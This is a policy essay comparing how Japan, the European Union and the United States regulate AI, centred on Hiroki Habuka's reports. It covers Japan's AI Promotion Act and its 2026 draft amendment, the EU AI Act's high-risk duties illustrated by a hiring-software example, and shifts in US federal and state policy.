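# Hiroki Habuka's comparison of AI regulation in Japan, the European Union and the United States

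## Habuka and the Japanese approach he starts from

Hiroki Habuka is a Japanese lawyer who compares how Japan, the European Union and the United States regulate artificial intelligence (AI). As deputy director for global digital governance at Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), he worked on privacy, data security and digital platforms. He also wrote several white papers on "agile governance", the idea that rules should set goals and that governments should keep revising them together with companies, experts and the public. He is now a research professor at Kyoto University's law school, head of the company Smart Governance, and a non-resident associate of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. He also leads the AI Governance Association of Japan, in which nearly 100 companies, mainly Japanese, share practices and draft policy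 recommendations. In the CSIS interview *Unpacking Japan’s AI Policy with Hiroki Habuka* (2025), the host, Gregory Allen, told him that his white papers "really were the foundation of Japanese AI governance policy".

Habuka is therefore assessing a policy that he helped design, and he represents companies affected by it. His reports are a good guide to what the policy is, but their claims about whether it works need support from a second source.

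### Hard law, soft law and the G7

In his 2023 report for CSIS, *Japan's Approach to AI Regulation*, Habuka uses "regulation" for both hard law (binding rules that carry sanctions, such as statutes) and soft law (guidelines, codes and standards that are not binding by themselves). He can therefore describe a good deal of AI regulation in Japan, which then had no general AI statute.

Soft law can still have legal consequences. Habuka said in the interview that most Japanese guidance is reference material, but that a company that follows it may lower its risk in a civil suit. The law firm Clifford Chance similarly wrote in *Still no fines, still no mandates* (2026) that the guidelines Japan had issued by April 2026 create no obligations or penalties, but that following them may help when someone questions whether directors did their duty. In *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to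 combat IP infringement*, Japan Today reported on a newer example, non-binding draft rules on intellectual property that urge companies to disclose how they collect training data. Under the final code of August 2026, as Sekiguchi (2026) describes it in *Japan's AI code puts 'explain' to the test*, a provider that does not disclose is expected to explain why.

In 2023, when Japan held the presidency of the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies, Habuka divided its members into two groups. France, Germany, Italy and Canada took a "holistic and hard-law-based" approach, with duties for at least high-risk AI and significant sanctions for breaking them. The three European countries were in this group because of the EU AI Act, then still a draft, and Canada because of its own bill. Japan and the United Kingdom took a "sector-specific and soft-law-based" approach, which relied on existing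 law in fields such as finance or transport, supplemented by guidance. He put the United States in this second group too, but only "at this moment", because Congress was considering an Algorithmic Accountability Act.

Parts of this account are out of date, because Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025 and Japan is now preparing binding duties of its own. Habuka's other observation has held up better. He found that one camp's drafts and the other's guidance had much the same content: the same principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), impact assessments, record-keeping and information for the people affected. Neither camp had settled the difficult details, such as how to explain an algorithm in plain language or how to evaluate a risk that is hard to measure. Habuka takes the overlap as grounds for cooperation. It also weakens one objection to hard law,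 since a company that already follows the guidance in earnest would be doing much of what a statute would require.

### The case for agile governance

Habuka starts from the premise that AI changes faster than legislators can write laws. A detailed, static rule ties companies to the technology its drafters had in mind, and it may miss whatever comes next. In 2023 he cited METI's 2021 conclusion that "legally-binding horizontal requirements for AI systems are deemed unnecessary at the moment", where "horizontal" means applying across all sectors.

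In his CSIS paper *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation* (2025), Habuka argues that AI systems mostly amplify dangers that already exist, because they draw inferences from large datasets by statistical methods. If so, existing law already covers most of the harm. He points to Japan's competition authority, which studied whether pricing algorithms could form cartels and concluded that the existing Antimonopoly Act could deal with most of the problems. Firms that trade at high speed by algorithm must already register with the government, run a risk management system and keep records.

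Habuka concludes from these two steps that a detailed AI statute would burden companies and slow useful inventions without addressing the harms that matter. He argues that government should instead publish guidance, update it in dialogue with those concerned, and amend the law of a particular field when a concrete problem appears.

The argument's second step does not follow easily from its first. Detailed rules go out of date, which is a reason to write general ones, but a general rule can still be binding. For example, a statute might require developers to keep their models from causing a defined kind of harm and leave the method to standards. The case against binding law therefore rests mainly on the claim that AI amplifies old risks, but amplifying a risk can make an existing law ineffective. Chemical weapons are an old danger, but the rules against them depend on few people knowing how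 to make them. Habuka acknowledged in the interview that generative AI had made such knowledge easier to get.

The Japanese approach also rests on a cultural premise. Habuka told Allen that Japanese companies are perhaps "too compliant", and that government advisers had cited this in arguing against new rules, which might frighten firms off AI altogether. Allen inferred that guidance works unusually well in Japan, and Habuka agreed. But companies that treat guidance as binding bear much of the burden of a rule that no parliament has voted on. The premise also covers only Japanese companies, and American companies make several of the most capable models.

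### Regulation "on" AI and regulation "for" AI

Habuka separates regulation *on* AI, which manages its risks, from regulation *for* AI, which removes legal obstacles to its use. He considers regulation for AI equally important, though it is discussed less. His examples include amendments that took effect in 2020 and allowed cars to drive themselves on public roads under certain conditions. Honda had a legally approved model out in 2021. Credit companies once had to set limits with a statutory formula based on income and family structure, but certified companies may now use data and AI instead. Plant operators normally have to shut down once a year for a safety inspection, but those with certified advanced technology, including AI and drones, may inspect without stopping for up to eight years.

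The largest reform concerned what the government calls "analog regulations", rules that require a person to inspect something by eye, attend a site or keep paper records. In his later report for CSIS, *Japan’s Agile AI Governance in Action* (2025), Habuka writes that the government had revised 7,983 of the 8,162 laws, regulations and circulars on its list, or about 98 per cent, by the end of May 2025. He concludes that such rules have almost disappeared.

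The revised rules allow AI to replace a human inspector, but Habuka acknowledges that they don't specify what kind of AI is good enough or who is responsible for a violation when the system fails. He expects companies to hesitate until both points are settled. The list of rules was also incomplete. Ziegler (2026), in *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz*, reported on 5 December 2026 that the government intends to review more than 16,000 laws and rules to make room for AI, about twice the number on the earlier list.

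### The AI Promotion Act

Japan's AI law, the AI Promotion Act, passed in May 2025 and came fully into force on 1 September. The Cabinet Office says the act was introduced because Japan lags in developing and using AI and because many citizens are uneasy about its risks (内閣府, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（ＡＩ法）*). Habuka reads the act as a plan-do-check-act cycle, a quality-management method in which an organisation plans, carries out the plan, checks the results and corrects course.

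| Step | Who acts | What the act provides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan | AI Strategic Headquarters, under the prime minister | Proposes an AI Basic Plan, which the Cabinet then adopts |
| Do | National and local governments | Support research, shared data centres and training; write guidelines; use AI in their own offices |
| Do | Research institutions, businesses, citizens | Spread research; use AI to raise efficiency and create industries; take an interest in AI |
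| Check | National government | Gathers information on trends; analyses cases in which improper use of AI infringed people's rights |
| Act | National government | Amends laws, guidelines or the plan; gives companies guidance and advice |

The act's obligations on private parties are "duties to endeavor". Businesses should also cooperate with government measures, but the act sets no penalty for a company that ignores the government's advice. The company faces a penalty only if its conduct breaks another law, such as one on privacy, copyright or product safety.

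Some of those other laws are getting stricter. In 2025 Habuka discussed a planned amendment of the privacy law, mainly because it would help AI developers by relaxing consent rules. The amendments that the Diet, Japan's parliament, passed on 10 July 2026 also introduced administrative fines, as PwC notes in *Amendments to Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2026). They affect foreign companies that handle the data of people in Japan.

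### The proposals of 2024 and the Interim Report

Habuka says that Japanese policy has barely changed since about 2016. That account is hardest to reconcile with the first half of 2024, when Japan seemed set to regulate large models directly. In February, four lawyers and a law professor working with the ruling Liberal Democratic Party produced a concept paper (殿村 (Tonomura), 岡田 (Okada) and colleagues (2024), *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案*). They described the EU, the United States and China as moving towards legal control of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, and asked whether Japan needed such a law too. In May, the Cabinet Office's AI strategy team (AI戦略チーム) published *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (2024), which has a section on the developers of high-impact, high-risk AI. Habuka says both papers recommended new rules for large foundation models.

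An expert committee under the Cabinet Office, the AI Policy Study Group, then took over. In its Interim Report of 4 February 2025 (AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会, *中間とりまとめ*), the committee dropped the idea. It preferred existing sector laws and voluntary effort by companies, and it proposed a central government body that would collect information but have no power to punish. It also said that any future rule should be based on actual risk rather than the size of a model. The AI Promotion Act grew out of this report.

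Habuka calls the 2024 papers an exception and thinks developments in the EU and the United States probably contributed to it. He gives three reasons for the return to the earlier approach. Experts still could not reliably assess the safety of advanced models. The climate abroad had changed, with President Trump's repeal of the Biden administration's AI order and European worries about overregulation. And the ruling party had lost its majority in October 2024, which made ambitious legislation hard to pass. Only the first reason bears on whether the rules were a good idea, since the other two could explain why the government gave them up even if they had been needed.

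Habuka had some criticisms of the result. In the CSIS paper of early 2025, he wrote that start-ups often lack the resources for safety work, so a policy that leaves safety to companies has to make it cheaper for them. He wanted the new central body to keep producing legal interpretations, evaluation methods and model contract terms. He also objected to the study group's "closed, non-transparent discussions". However, the government's summary, AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会's *中間とりまとめ 概要*, reports that the group met seven times and heard from 15 researchers, companies and others. AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会's *「中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見募集結果* (2025) then counts 4,557 public comments on the draft in four weeks, and Habuka's own association was among the organisations that commented. This weakens his objection only a little, because commenting on a finished draft gives people much less influence than helping to write it.

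His most useful warning was that if the government asks companies to report voluntarily and then criticises them for what they disclose, the companies that cooperate will suffer while those that refuse escape scrutiny.

### The draft bill of November 2026

On 27 November 2026 a government panel outlined a bill to amend the act. Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) that providers of advanced AI services would have to take measures against cyberattacks, and that the drafters apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. A fuller version of the Jiji report in Tuoi Tre News, *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026), says that companies would also have to report serious incidents, and that the government could make recommendations, issue orders and punish companies that disobey the orders. Kyodo, relayed by IT之家 in *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), described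 the bill as a response to threats such as AI running out of control.

A Cabinet Office working group set out the reasoning in an outline it circulated on 18 November, which the news site 日本時事新聞 covered in *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026). The group kept most of the existing policy. It said regulating AI development and use as such was inappropriate, and it left most risks to existing laws and guidelines. The new duties would apply to providers whose models could play a central part in serious harm, either through misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive terrorism, or through unexpected behaviour. They would also cover foreign services that people in Japan use "to a certain extent". Companies that only build another firm's model into their products would probably not face the full duties.

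The group calls the penalties "indirect". A provider can be punished for failing to report or for defying the government's instructions, but not for neglecting safety alone.

The severity of the punishment is much less certain. The November outline specified neither the type of penalty nor a maximum, and Jiji gave no figures. Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, an article on a small technology site, reports fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000), prison terms of up to a year, on-site inspections and a plan to submit the bill to the Diet in 2027. These details are provisional until the government publishes a text. If the reported fine is correct, it is modest for the largest developers compared with the EU's maximum for general-purpose models, which the working group's comparison table gives as 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros.

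The group went beyond advice because some companies had not cooperated when officials used Article 16 of the act, which lets the government gather information and offer guidance. The outline does not name the companies. At the group's first meeting, on 28 October, one member had already said that the voluntary system worked in some places and not in others, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). Another pointed out that sector laws cover uses of AI but not the development and testing of models.

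The companies that testified on 11 November disagreed about the remedy. Anthropic's Japanese arm called voluntary efforts insufficient and supported clear rules, with government oversight, for developers of the most advanced models. Google warned against rigid rules and opposed any duty that would apply before a model's release. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, worried that rules that didn't apply to foreign providers would put the burden on domestic firms.

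### Revision or refutation

Habuka's reports of 2023 and 2025 predate the bill, but the bill can still be compared with the approach they describe. In 2023 he wrote that agile governance includes adjusting the regulatory system itself, including "the extent to which laws should be provided". METI had found binding rules unnecessary only "at the moment". The study group's Interim Report recommended that work on the legal framework continue, and a supplementary article of the AI Promotion Act requires the government to review how the act is working and take any measures needed. The 2026 working group is part of that review. Officials asked for information, found that some companies would not give it, and proposed a duty to report. In Habuka's terms, they checked and then acted, less than 15 months after the law came fully into force.

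The problem with this defence is that if every change of course counts as a revision, no event could show that agile governance had failed. The procedure can be judged separately from the predictions that came with it, and it has held up reasonably well. The bill is narrow, leaves the guidelines in place, and selects models by capability, which fits the Interim Report's objection to size as a test.

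Habuka's predictions have held up less well. He defended the 2025 settlement by arguing that AI mainly amplifies existing risks, which existing law can handle. The working group now finds that the most capable models may pose "unknown risks", or harm on a new scale, that current law cannot handle. The settlement also relied on companies cooperating voluntarily, and some did not. To his credit, Habuka warned that firms which refused might escape scrutiny. His remedy was to treat cooperative firms gently, but the government has chosen to compel the rest.

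His description of the 2024 proposals as an exception also looks weaker. Three of the five people who wrote the ruling party's concept paper, Tonomura, Okada and Ikegai, sit on the seven-member working group of 2026, and Habuka is not a member. The idea that the Interim Report set aside has returned in a narrower form, partly through the same people. Faisal reports a timetable under which the Diet will take it up in 2027, three years after they first raised it.

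## Japan and the EU AI Act: required procedures or judged results

The Japanese bill of November 2026 would bind a few companies that develop the most capable models. The EU AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, reaches far more companies because it regulates AI mainly by what people use it for. The Act therefore places many duties on the maker of a simple program that sorts job applications and may place almost none on the maker of a sophisticated video game.

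### Risk levels, duties and dates

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. High-risk systems are legal only if the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) meets binding duties. Chatbots and tools that generate images or text fall under lighter transparency rules. The Act imposes few rules on the remaining systems, which are the majority.

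A system can be classed as high-risk in two ways, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). One is through product safety law, for example when AI controls a safety function in a surgical robot. The other is through Annex III of the Act, a list of sensitive uses that includes hiring, exam scoring, credit scoring and remote biometric identification.

Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, write technical documentation, keep logs, allow for human oversight and run a quality management system. Before selling a system, they must put it through a conformity assessment (a check against the Act's requirements), then sign a declaration, attach the CE mark and, where the Act requires it, enter the system in an EU database. Article 16, as reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, also requires them to correct faults and to prove compliance when a national authority asks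 with good reason.

These duties don't apply yet. Those for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU legislators postponed them by 16 months in the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* of 8 July 2026. They said compliance was costing more than expected because technical standards were late and national authorities weren't ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the current dates.

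| Date | What starts to apply |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; enforcement of the rules already in application |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems under Annex III, including hiring and credit scoring |
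| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The Omnibus text also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, until their design changes significantly. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. A company that launches hiring software for private employers in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for as long as it doesn't significantly change the design.

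### The two differences Habuka names

In his October 2025 report for CSIS, Habuka compares the EU's duties with Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, the government's non-binding guide to managing AI risk. He again finds much in common, but also two important differences.

The EU puts extra duties on AI used for personnel decisions, credit scoring and emotion inference, whereas Japan relies on its existing labour and financial laws and adds no special obligations for AI. The EU and Japan also differ on when the state can act. A European authority can penalise a provider for skipping a required step. In Japan the same steps are advice, and officials decide whether to enforce the law based on whether a harmful outcome has occurred.

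Habuka understates the EU's restrictions on emotion recognition by listing it among the high-risk uses. Since February 2025 the Act has banned it in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and only other uses count as high-risk. An EU employer therefore can't lawfully use software to detect the mood of call-centre staff, even if it keeps good records.

### A hiring tool under both systems

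A hypothetical company with a turnover of €10 million makes software that ranks job applicants. The software compares each CV with the job description and with data on past hires, then shows the recruiter the top five. The company has kept no records of the risks, and its product has caused no visible harm.

The European Commission's *Employment*, a guide to the Act's employment rules, describes almost exactly this product. Its classification depends on how much the software influences who gets the job. The product is high-risk even though recruiters can override the ranking, because the ranking is a primary input to their decision. Tools that only schedule interviews or file CVs in a searchable database are exempt, and a tool that helps candidates improve their own CVs is outside the category.

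If the company launches after 2 December 2027, it breaks the law with its first sale. The national authority can ask for the documentation, and not having it is an offence whether or not the software has treated anyone unfairly. Article 99 of *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), as reproduced in the AGORA database, sets the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower to small ones, so this company could be fined up to €300,000. In December 2026, however, the duty to keep these records cannot be enforced in Paris or Tokyo.

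In Japan the company has ignored the guidelines but broken no AI law, so officials could only advise it to do better.

Suppose next that the software ranks women below equally qualified men, because it learned from employers who had mostly hired men. A rejected applicant doesn't know where the software ranked her, and her case alone can't reveal a pattern. The recruiter sees the top five and has little reason to look at the rest. The maker could find the fault by comparing men's and women's scores, but it has never done so.

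The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have ways of detecting and correcting biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The Omnibus also allows other companies, including employers who use such systems, to process specially protected data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, when a bias check strictly requires it. Public bodies that enforce anti-discrimination law can obtain the provider's documentation through the market surveillance authority. Employers must tell applicants that a high-risk system is involved (Article 26), and a rejected applicant can complain to that authority (Article 85) or ask the employer to explain the system's role in the decision (Article 86).

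The Act's procedures have gaps. Under Article 43, makers of hiring software carry out their own conformity assessments. A company that keeps no records may also fail to register its product, so the authority may never learn of it. A company can also keep complete records of a worthless test. Even so, several people would have a reason to investigate and evidence to examine.

Habuka doesn't name the Japanese labour law that would deal with such a case. *AI Watch*, the law firm White & Case's guide to regulation around the world, also includes no labour law in its list of existing Japanese laws that affect AI, though the list isn't exhaustive. The Equal Employment Opportunity Act is relevant to the example because it requires employers to give men and women equal opportunities in recruitment. But the employer may know no more about the ranking than the applicant does.

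### Who pays when AI causes harm in Japan

Habuka's 2023 CSIS paper, *Japan’s Approach to AI Regulation and Its Impact on the 2023 G7*, describes problems that a claim against the software's maker would face. Under Japanese civil law, someone who suffers damage can claim compensation from a negligent developer or operator. Habuka wrote that negligence is hard to establish for AI because its output is unpredictable and the causes of that output are difficult to identify. Japan's Product Liability Act lightens the victim's burden of proof, but it covers only tangible objects. It may therefore apply to a robot containing AI, but it doesn't apply to the AI program itself, so the applicant couldn't use it to sue over hiring software that runs on a remote server.

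In the CSIS interview, Habuka added that Japanese businesses are very reluctant to go to court and prefer to reach agreement in advance or settle. This also makes it harder to regulate AI by responding to harmful outcomes, because private settlements leave little public evidence for regulators or later victims to learn from.

Taken together, these points weaken the Japanese side of his 2025 comparison. Judging by outcomes works well when people can see the harm and trace its cause, as they often can after a car crash. Discrimination by a ranking program is hard to see and hard to trace. The missing risk records would have been some of the best evidence, and in Japan the maker was free not to keep them. (A court might hold their absence against the maker, but only after someone had found enough reason to sue.)

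The Japanese government has begun to address part of the problem. On 24 November 2026, a panel of 12 experts, chaired by University of Tokyo professor Joji Shishido, began discussing liability and relief for damage caused by AI. According to Jiji Press's *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability* (2026), the immediate reason is the spread of AI agents, programs that carry out several tasks from one simple instruction. If an agent buys the wrong thing or fails to cancel a hotel booking, current law doesn't make clear whether the user, the service provider or the developer is responsible. Akihisa Shiozaki, the state minister for digital transformation, said he wanted to avoid "a vacuum of responsibility". The panel hopes to report as early as June 2027.

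Its work could considerably strengthen the Japanese approach, since enforcement by outcome depends on knowing who is responsible for the outcome. But the examples reported so far involve customers who will notice the problem. A rule on who pays for a missed cancellation wouldn't help an applicant who never learns that software gave her a lower score.

### Procedures in Japan, goals in Europe

Habuka's contrast is also less clear-cut than it looks in the 2025 report, because Japan already punishes businesses for skipping some procedures. For example, a high-speed trader without the required risk management system breaks the law even if it harms nobody. The Digital Platform Transparency Act similarly requires large online malls, app stores and advertising businesses to disclose the main factors behind their search rankings.

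Under the platform law, a shop that sells through a large Japanese online mall has a legal right to information about what determines its ranking, but on Habuka's account, a job applicant ranked by software gets no special protection of this kind. Japanese legislators have required procedures in markets where they saw a concrete problem, so they evidently don't object to procedures as such. This is consistent with sector-specific regulation, but it doesn't explain why hiring isn't one of those markets.

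The EU sometimes sets a goal and leaves the method to companies. The Omnibus bans the sale of image generators that foreseeably and repeatedly produce intimate pictures of real people without their consent, unless the provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards. The suggested safeguards include filtering training data, training the model to refuse and blocking certain outputs, but providers can choose their own methods and change them as the technology changes. This approach is close to what Habuka wants from agile governance, except that it is binding.

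The two systems differ mainly in their default. For a listed use such as hiring, the EU requires the procedure unless an exception applies, while Japan requires nothing specific to AI until lawmakers for that sector add a requirement.

### The cultural explanation

Habuka argues that the EU and Japan treat AI that evaluates people differently because of culture. In his view, Europeans see AI strictly as a human tool and so are uneasy when it judges humans, while Japan is more accepting of a "horizontal relationship between humans and AI". The EU requires human oversight of high-risk systems and Japan does not, which he takes as a sign of this difference.

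The October 2025 report offers almost no independent evidence that Japan's laws follow from its culture, because its main evidence of the culture is the laws themselves. Habuka said more about the culture in the interview seven months earlier, where he described a long tradition of robots as friends in Japanese animation, manga and literature. He said this may go back to animistic beliefs in which animals, trees and even stones have spirits, and asked why computers should not have them too.

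These are reasons to expect affection for robots, but they don't show that Japanese people would accept an invisible program deciding who gets an interview. Habuka cites no survey showing that they would mind this less than Europeans would, and some of his other material suggests the opposite. Japan's 2019 *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* begin with human dignity, and the Cabinet Office justified the AI Promotion Act partly by citing Japanese citizens' unease about AI.

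The European reasons for regulating hiring software are also more practical than Habuka suggests. The Commission says that AI may repeat historical patterns of discrimination, and that people often can't find out why a system reached a decision, which makes unfair treatment in hiring hard to detect. Someone who thought of AI as an equal could share both concerns, since human recruiters discriminate too. The EU also applies its high-risk rules to safety components in transport and to robot-assisted surgery, where the danger is physical injury rather than a machine judging a person.

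Culture may still play some part, but Habuka mentions other causes that would be easier to test, such as Japan's shrinking workforce, which gives the government a strong motive to spread AI quickly. The choice of explanation affects how one judges the policies. Habuka concludes that neither approach is more correct, which is a more natural conclusion about a difference in culture than about whether a victim of discrimination can find out what happened to her.

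### Innovation and safety

The clearest argument for accepting some risk from AI concerns driverless cars. *Can Japan teach Europe how to balance AI development with democratic values?*, a summary by the European Centre for Development Policy Management (ECDPM), a think tank, of a podcast on which it hosted Habuka, attributes the argument to "Japanese experts" without naming him. If driverless cars were 90 per cent safer than human drivers, they would reduce annual road deaths from 2,500 to 250. A regulator who banned any machine that might kill someone would therefore give up saving 2,250 lives a year to prevent 250 deaths.

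The arithmetic is correct on its assumptions, mainly that driverless cars replace all human driving. If they replaced a tenth of it, chosen at random, deaths would fall by 9 per cent, to 2,275. The other assumptions are that people travel as far as before and that better driving could have prevented deaths of every kind, including those caused by a pedestrian's mistake. Averages also don't show that thousands of cars with the same software could share a fault, or fall to the same cyberattack, on one day, whereas human drivers mostly make their errors separately.

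The central point still holds that demanding perfect safety can lead to deaths when the existing alternative is dangerous. This is a good argument against a ban but a much weaker one against the EU AI Act, which lets companies sell high-risk systems if they manage and document the risks. Showing that the cars are 90 per cent safer also requires records of distances, crashes and failures. Japan's road laws, too, set conditions for self-driving cars in advance rather than leaving everything until after a crash.

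The argument doesn't work well for some harms. Suppose recruiters wrongly reject 100 qualified applicants a year, spread evenly across the population, and software wrongly rejects only ten, all of them disabled. Errors have fallen by 90 per cent, as with the cars, but the software has discriminated against ten people, and the 90 who benefited can't consent to that on their behalf. The argument also works poorly for rare disasters, such as a terrorist attack with AI-designed weapons, because there is no reliable annual figure to reduce.

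The European approach has nonetheless burdened companies more than EU legislators expected, as they admitted when they postponed the high-risk duties. They also let all small and medium-sized companies use a simpler form of quality management that had been reserved for the very smallest. They mainly blamed late standards and unprepared authorities, which more time can fix. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, blames the Act itself, because she considers its demands on high-risk systems excessive. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only delayed the problem. If she is right, companies will face much the same burden in December 2027. Her criticism supports Habuka's worry about detailed rules, but it doesn't show that requiring no records would be better for a use such as hiring.

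Habuka doesn't think that safety and innovation always conflict. In an interview with Allen, he agreed that the Japanese government believed worries about AI's safety and reliability were slowing its adoption, and that work on safety would speed it up. He said that Japanese companies have built their reputation on safe products, and that AI is opaque and raises too many technical, organisational and legal questions for executives to settle alone. He gives the same explanation for why Japan placed its AI Safety Institute, which publishes methods for testing models, under the ministry responsible for economic growth.

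The claim is plausible, but Habuka offers no figures to show that companies adopted AI faster after receiving guidance. It is also hard to reconcile with the argument that new rules would frighten "too compliant" Japanese firms. If firms hesitate because they lack an agreed framework, a binding one with clear tests might reassure them more than advice would. Habuka would presumably answer that guidance offers the clarity without the threat of punishment. That may suit a company deciding whether to buy hiring software, but it does much less for the applicants, who cannot tell whether the company followed the guidance.

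## Japan and the United States: similar methods, different aims

EU legislators had to amend a statute to postpone the duties on hiring software. US federal policy on AI has changed more quickly, because much of it has consisted of presidential orders and promises by companies. Habuka has had to revise his description of US policy several times.

In 2023 Habuka grouped the United States with Japan, though he thought Congress might move it towards the EU's approach. In CSIS's *Shaping Global AI Governance* (2024), he and David Socol de la Osa counted about 80 American draft bills on AI, more than 30 of them about reducing risk. The policy already in place was much lighter. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told federal agencies to write rules and guidance for their own fields. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published a voluntary framework for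 managing AI risk. Companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had also made voluntary safety commitments to the White House.

Habuka and Socol de la Osa thought that Japan's proposed rules for large models matched the content of American companies' voluntary commitments. The ruling party's concept paper listed seven duties for developers, including outside checks for vulnerabilities and disclosure of a model's specifications. Japan's rules, however, would have been legally binding.

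### What an order and a promise can require

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. The agencies can impose duties on companies only where Congress has given them the power by statute. A president therefore can't create a licensing system for AI models just by ordering one. Just Security, a law and policy journal, expects courts would quickly stop any attempt that lacked plausible statutory backing.

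Most of Biden's order assigned work to agencies, but it also regulated some companies. In the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Adam Conner identifies two main categories of regulation in the order, one for AI companies and one for cloud companies. The first used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests.

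A later president can revoke such an order without a vote in Congress. President Trump revoked Biden's on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed a new order, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". NIST's framework stayed in place because it was nine months older than Biden's order and didn't depend on it.

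Voluntary commitments are even weaker. The government can't fine a company merely for breaking one, although a false public claim about safety may violate consumer protection law. Companies that never signed have no obligations under them. The 2023 commitments stayed in place after the repeal of Biden's order, but no one can enforce them.

In his interview with CSIS two months after the repeal, Habuka called the US approach "market-led", in contrast to European rulemaking and Japanese guidance. He also said that Americans are more willing than Japanese people to go to court. This difference suggests that the United States is better placed than Japan to regulate AI by its results, since lawsuits can make evidence of harm public.

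### Dominance and trust

Habuka's October 2025 report for CSIS compares Japan's policy with the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan. He finds the two countries' methods similar, since both prefer sector-specific regulation. The US federal government again stated that preference in its legislative proposals of March 2026, which oppose a new AI regulator and favour "sector-specific AI applications through existing regulatory bodies" (quoted in Newstex's *What the White House AI content licensing plan means for creators*).

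The first difference Habuka sees is in purpose. The Action Plan treats AI as a contest between nations and seeks "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Japan, in his account, wants the public to trust AI. But Japan wants that trust partly because it should speed up adoption, so he is comparing an American goal with a Japanese means to a goal. Japan's goals are closer to the American ones than this contrast implies. By his own summary, the AI Promotion Act starts from AI's importance to the economy and national security, and the first of its four principles includes strengthening Japan's international competitiveness. And Trump's January 2025 order names "human flourishing" as one purpose of American dominance.

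The aims still differ, because several countries can be competitive at once but only one can be dominant. This difference matters most when a government must decide whether to let its allies use its companies' best models.

### Control over what AI says

The second difference Habuka identifies is that the US government, unlike Japan's, tries to shape the content of AI output. The Action Plan calls for NIST to remove references to climate change and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework. It also calls for the AI that the government buys to pursue "objective truth".

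That last demand is a condition of selling to the government, as the title of an accompanying July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, suggests. Other companies can ignore it, and those that do sell to the government can offer the public a different model, although maintaining two versions costs money and some may prefer to change the only one they have. The NIST framework is voluntary, so companies may still test for the kinds of bias that the revised text no longer mentions. Habuka is right that the administration has views about what AI should say, but his phrase "interferes with the content of AI output itself" makes a purchasing requirement sound like a general rule on speech.

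Japan's record is also more mixed than the comparison suggests. In early 2025, members of the Diet brought up answers from DeepSeek, a Chinese model, that described the Senkaku Islands, which Japan and China both claim, as China's "inherent territory". According to Habuka's February 2025 paper for CSIS, Prime Minister Ishiba responded that the government would speed up legislation allowing it to issue guidance and, if that failed, take stronger measures against AI risks. Ishiba proposed no rule about AI output on territorial questions, but he did raise the prospect of new government powers in response to a chatbot's political statement. Habuka's October comparison omits the episode.

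### Exporting values or accommodating them

Habuka considers the third difference the most fundamental. He writes that the United States "aims for the export of its own values", while Japan seeks interoperability, meaning arrangements that let countries with different rules and values recognise each other's assessments. As evidence, he cites the Action Plan, which combines its standards on AI content with a programme to sell American technology abroad. According to an editorial by the US government broadcaster VOA, the packages on offer include hardware, data systems, models, security measures and applications for fields such as healthcare and education.

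A country that buys such a package will probably get some American assumptions with it, since a model's default answers reflect its developer's choices. But a hospital abroad can buy American chips without accepting the administration's views on diversity. To show that the programme exports values, Habuka would need to cite contract terms or technical standards that oblige buyers to adopt those values, and he cites none.

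Japan, like the United States, wants other countries to adopt certain values. In their 2024 report, Habuka and Socol de la Osa ask how the G7 can encourage others to take up its principles, "even in regions with differing political or cultural contexts". Those principles include democracy and human rights, which some governments reject. Japan's method is more accommodating because it relies on persuasion and lets each country write its own rules.

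### The states

Habuka's comparison covers only the federal government, which makes the United States look more like Japan than it is. California's SB 53, signed ten days before his October 2025 report came out, requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law firm Pillsbury notes that New York also has a law on frontier models and that Colorado has one on discrimination by algorithms. As passed in 2024, the Colorado law set requirements for AI used in decisions such as hiring, much as the EU does.

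These laws matter far outside their jurisdictions because several leading developers are based in California. A Japanese company that uses an American model may benefit from an incident report that Japanese law did not yet require in December 2026. Japan's draft bill of November 2026 would create a similar reporting duty.

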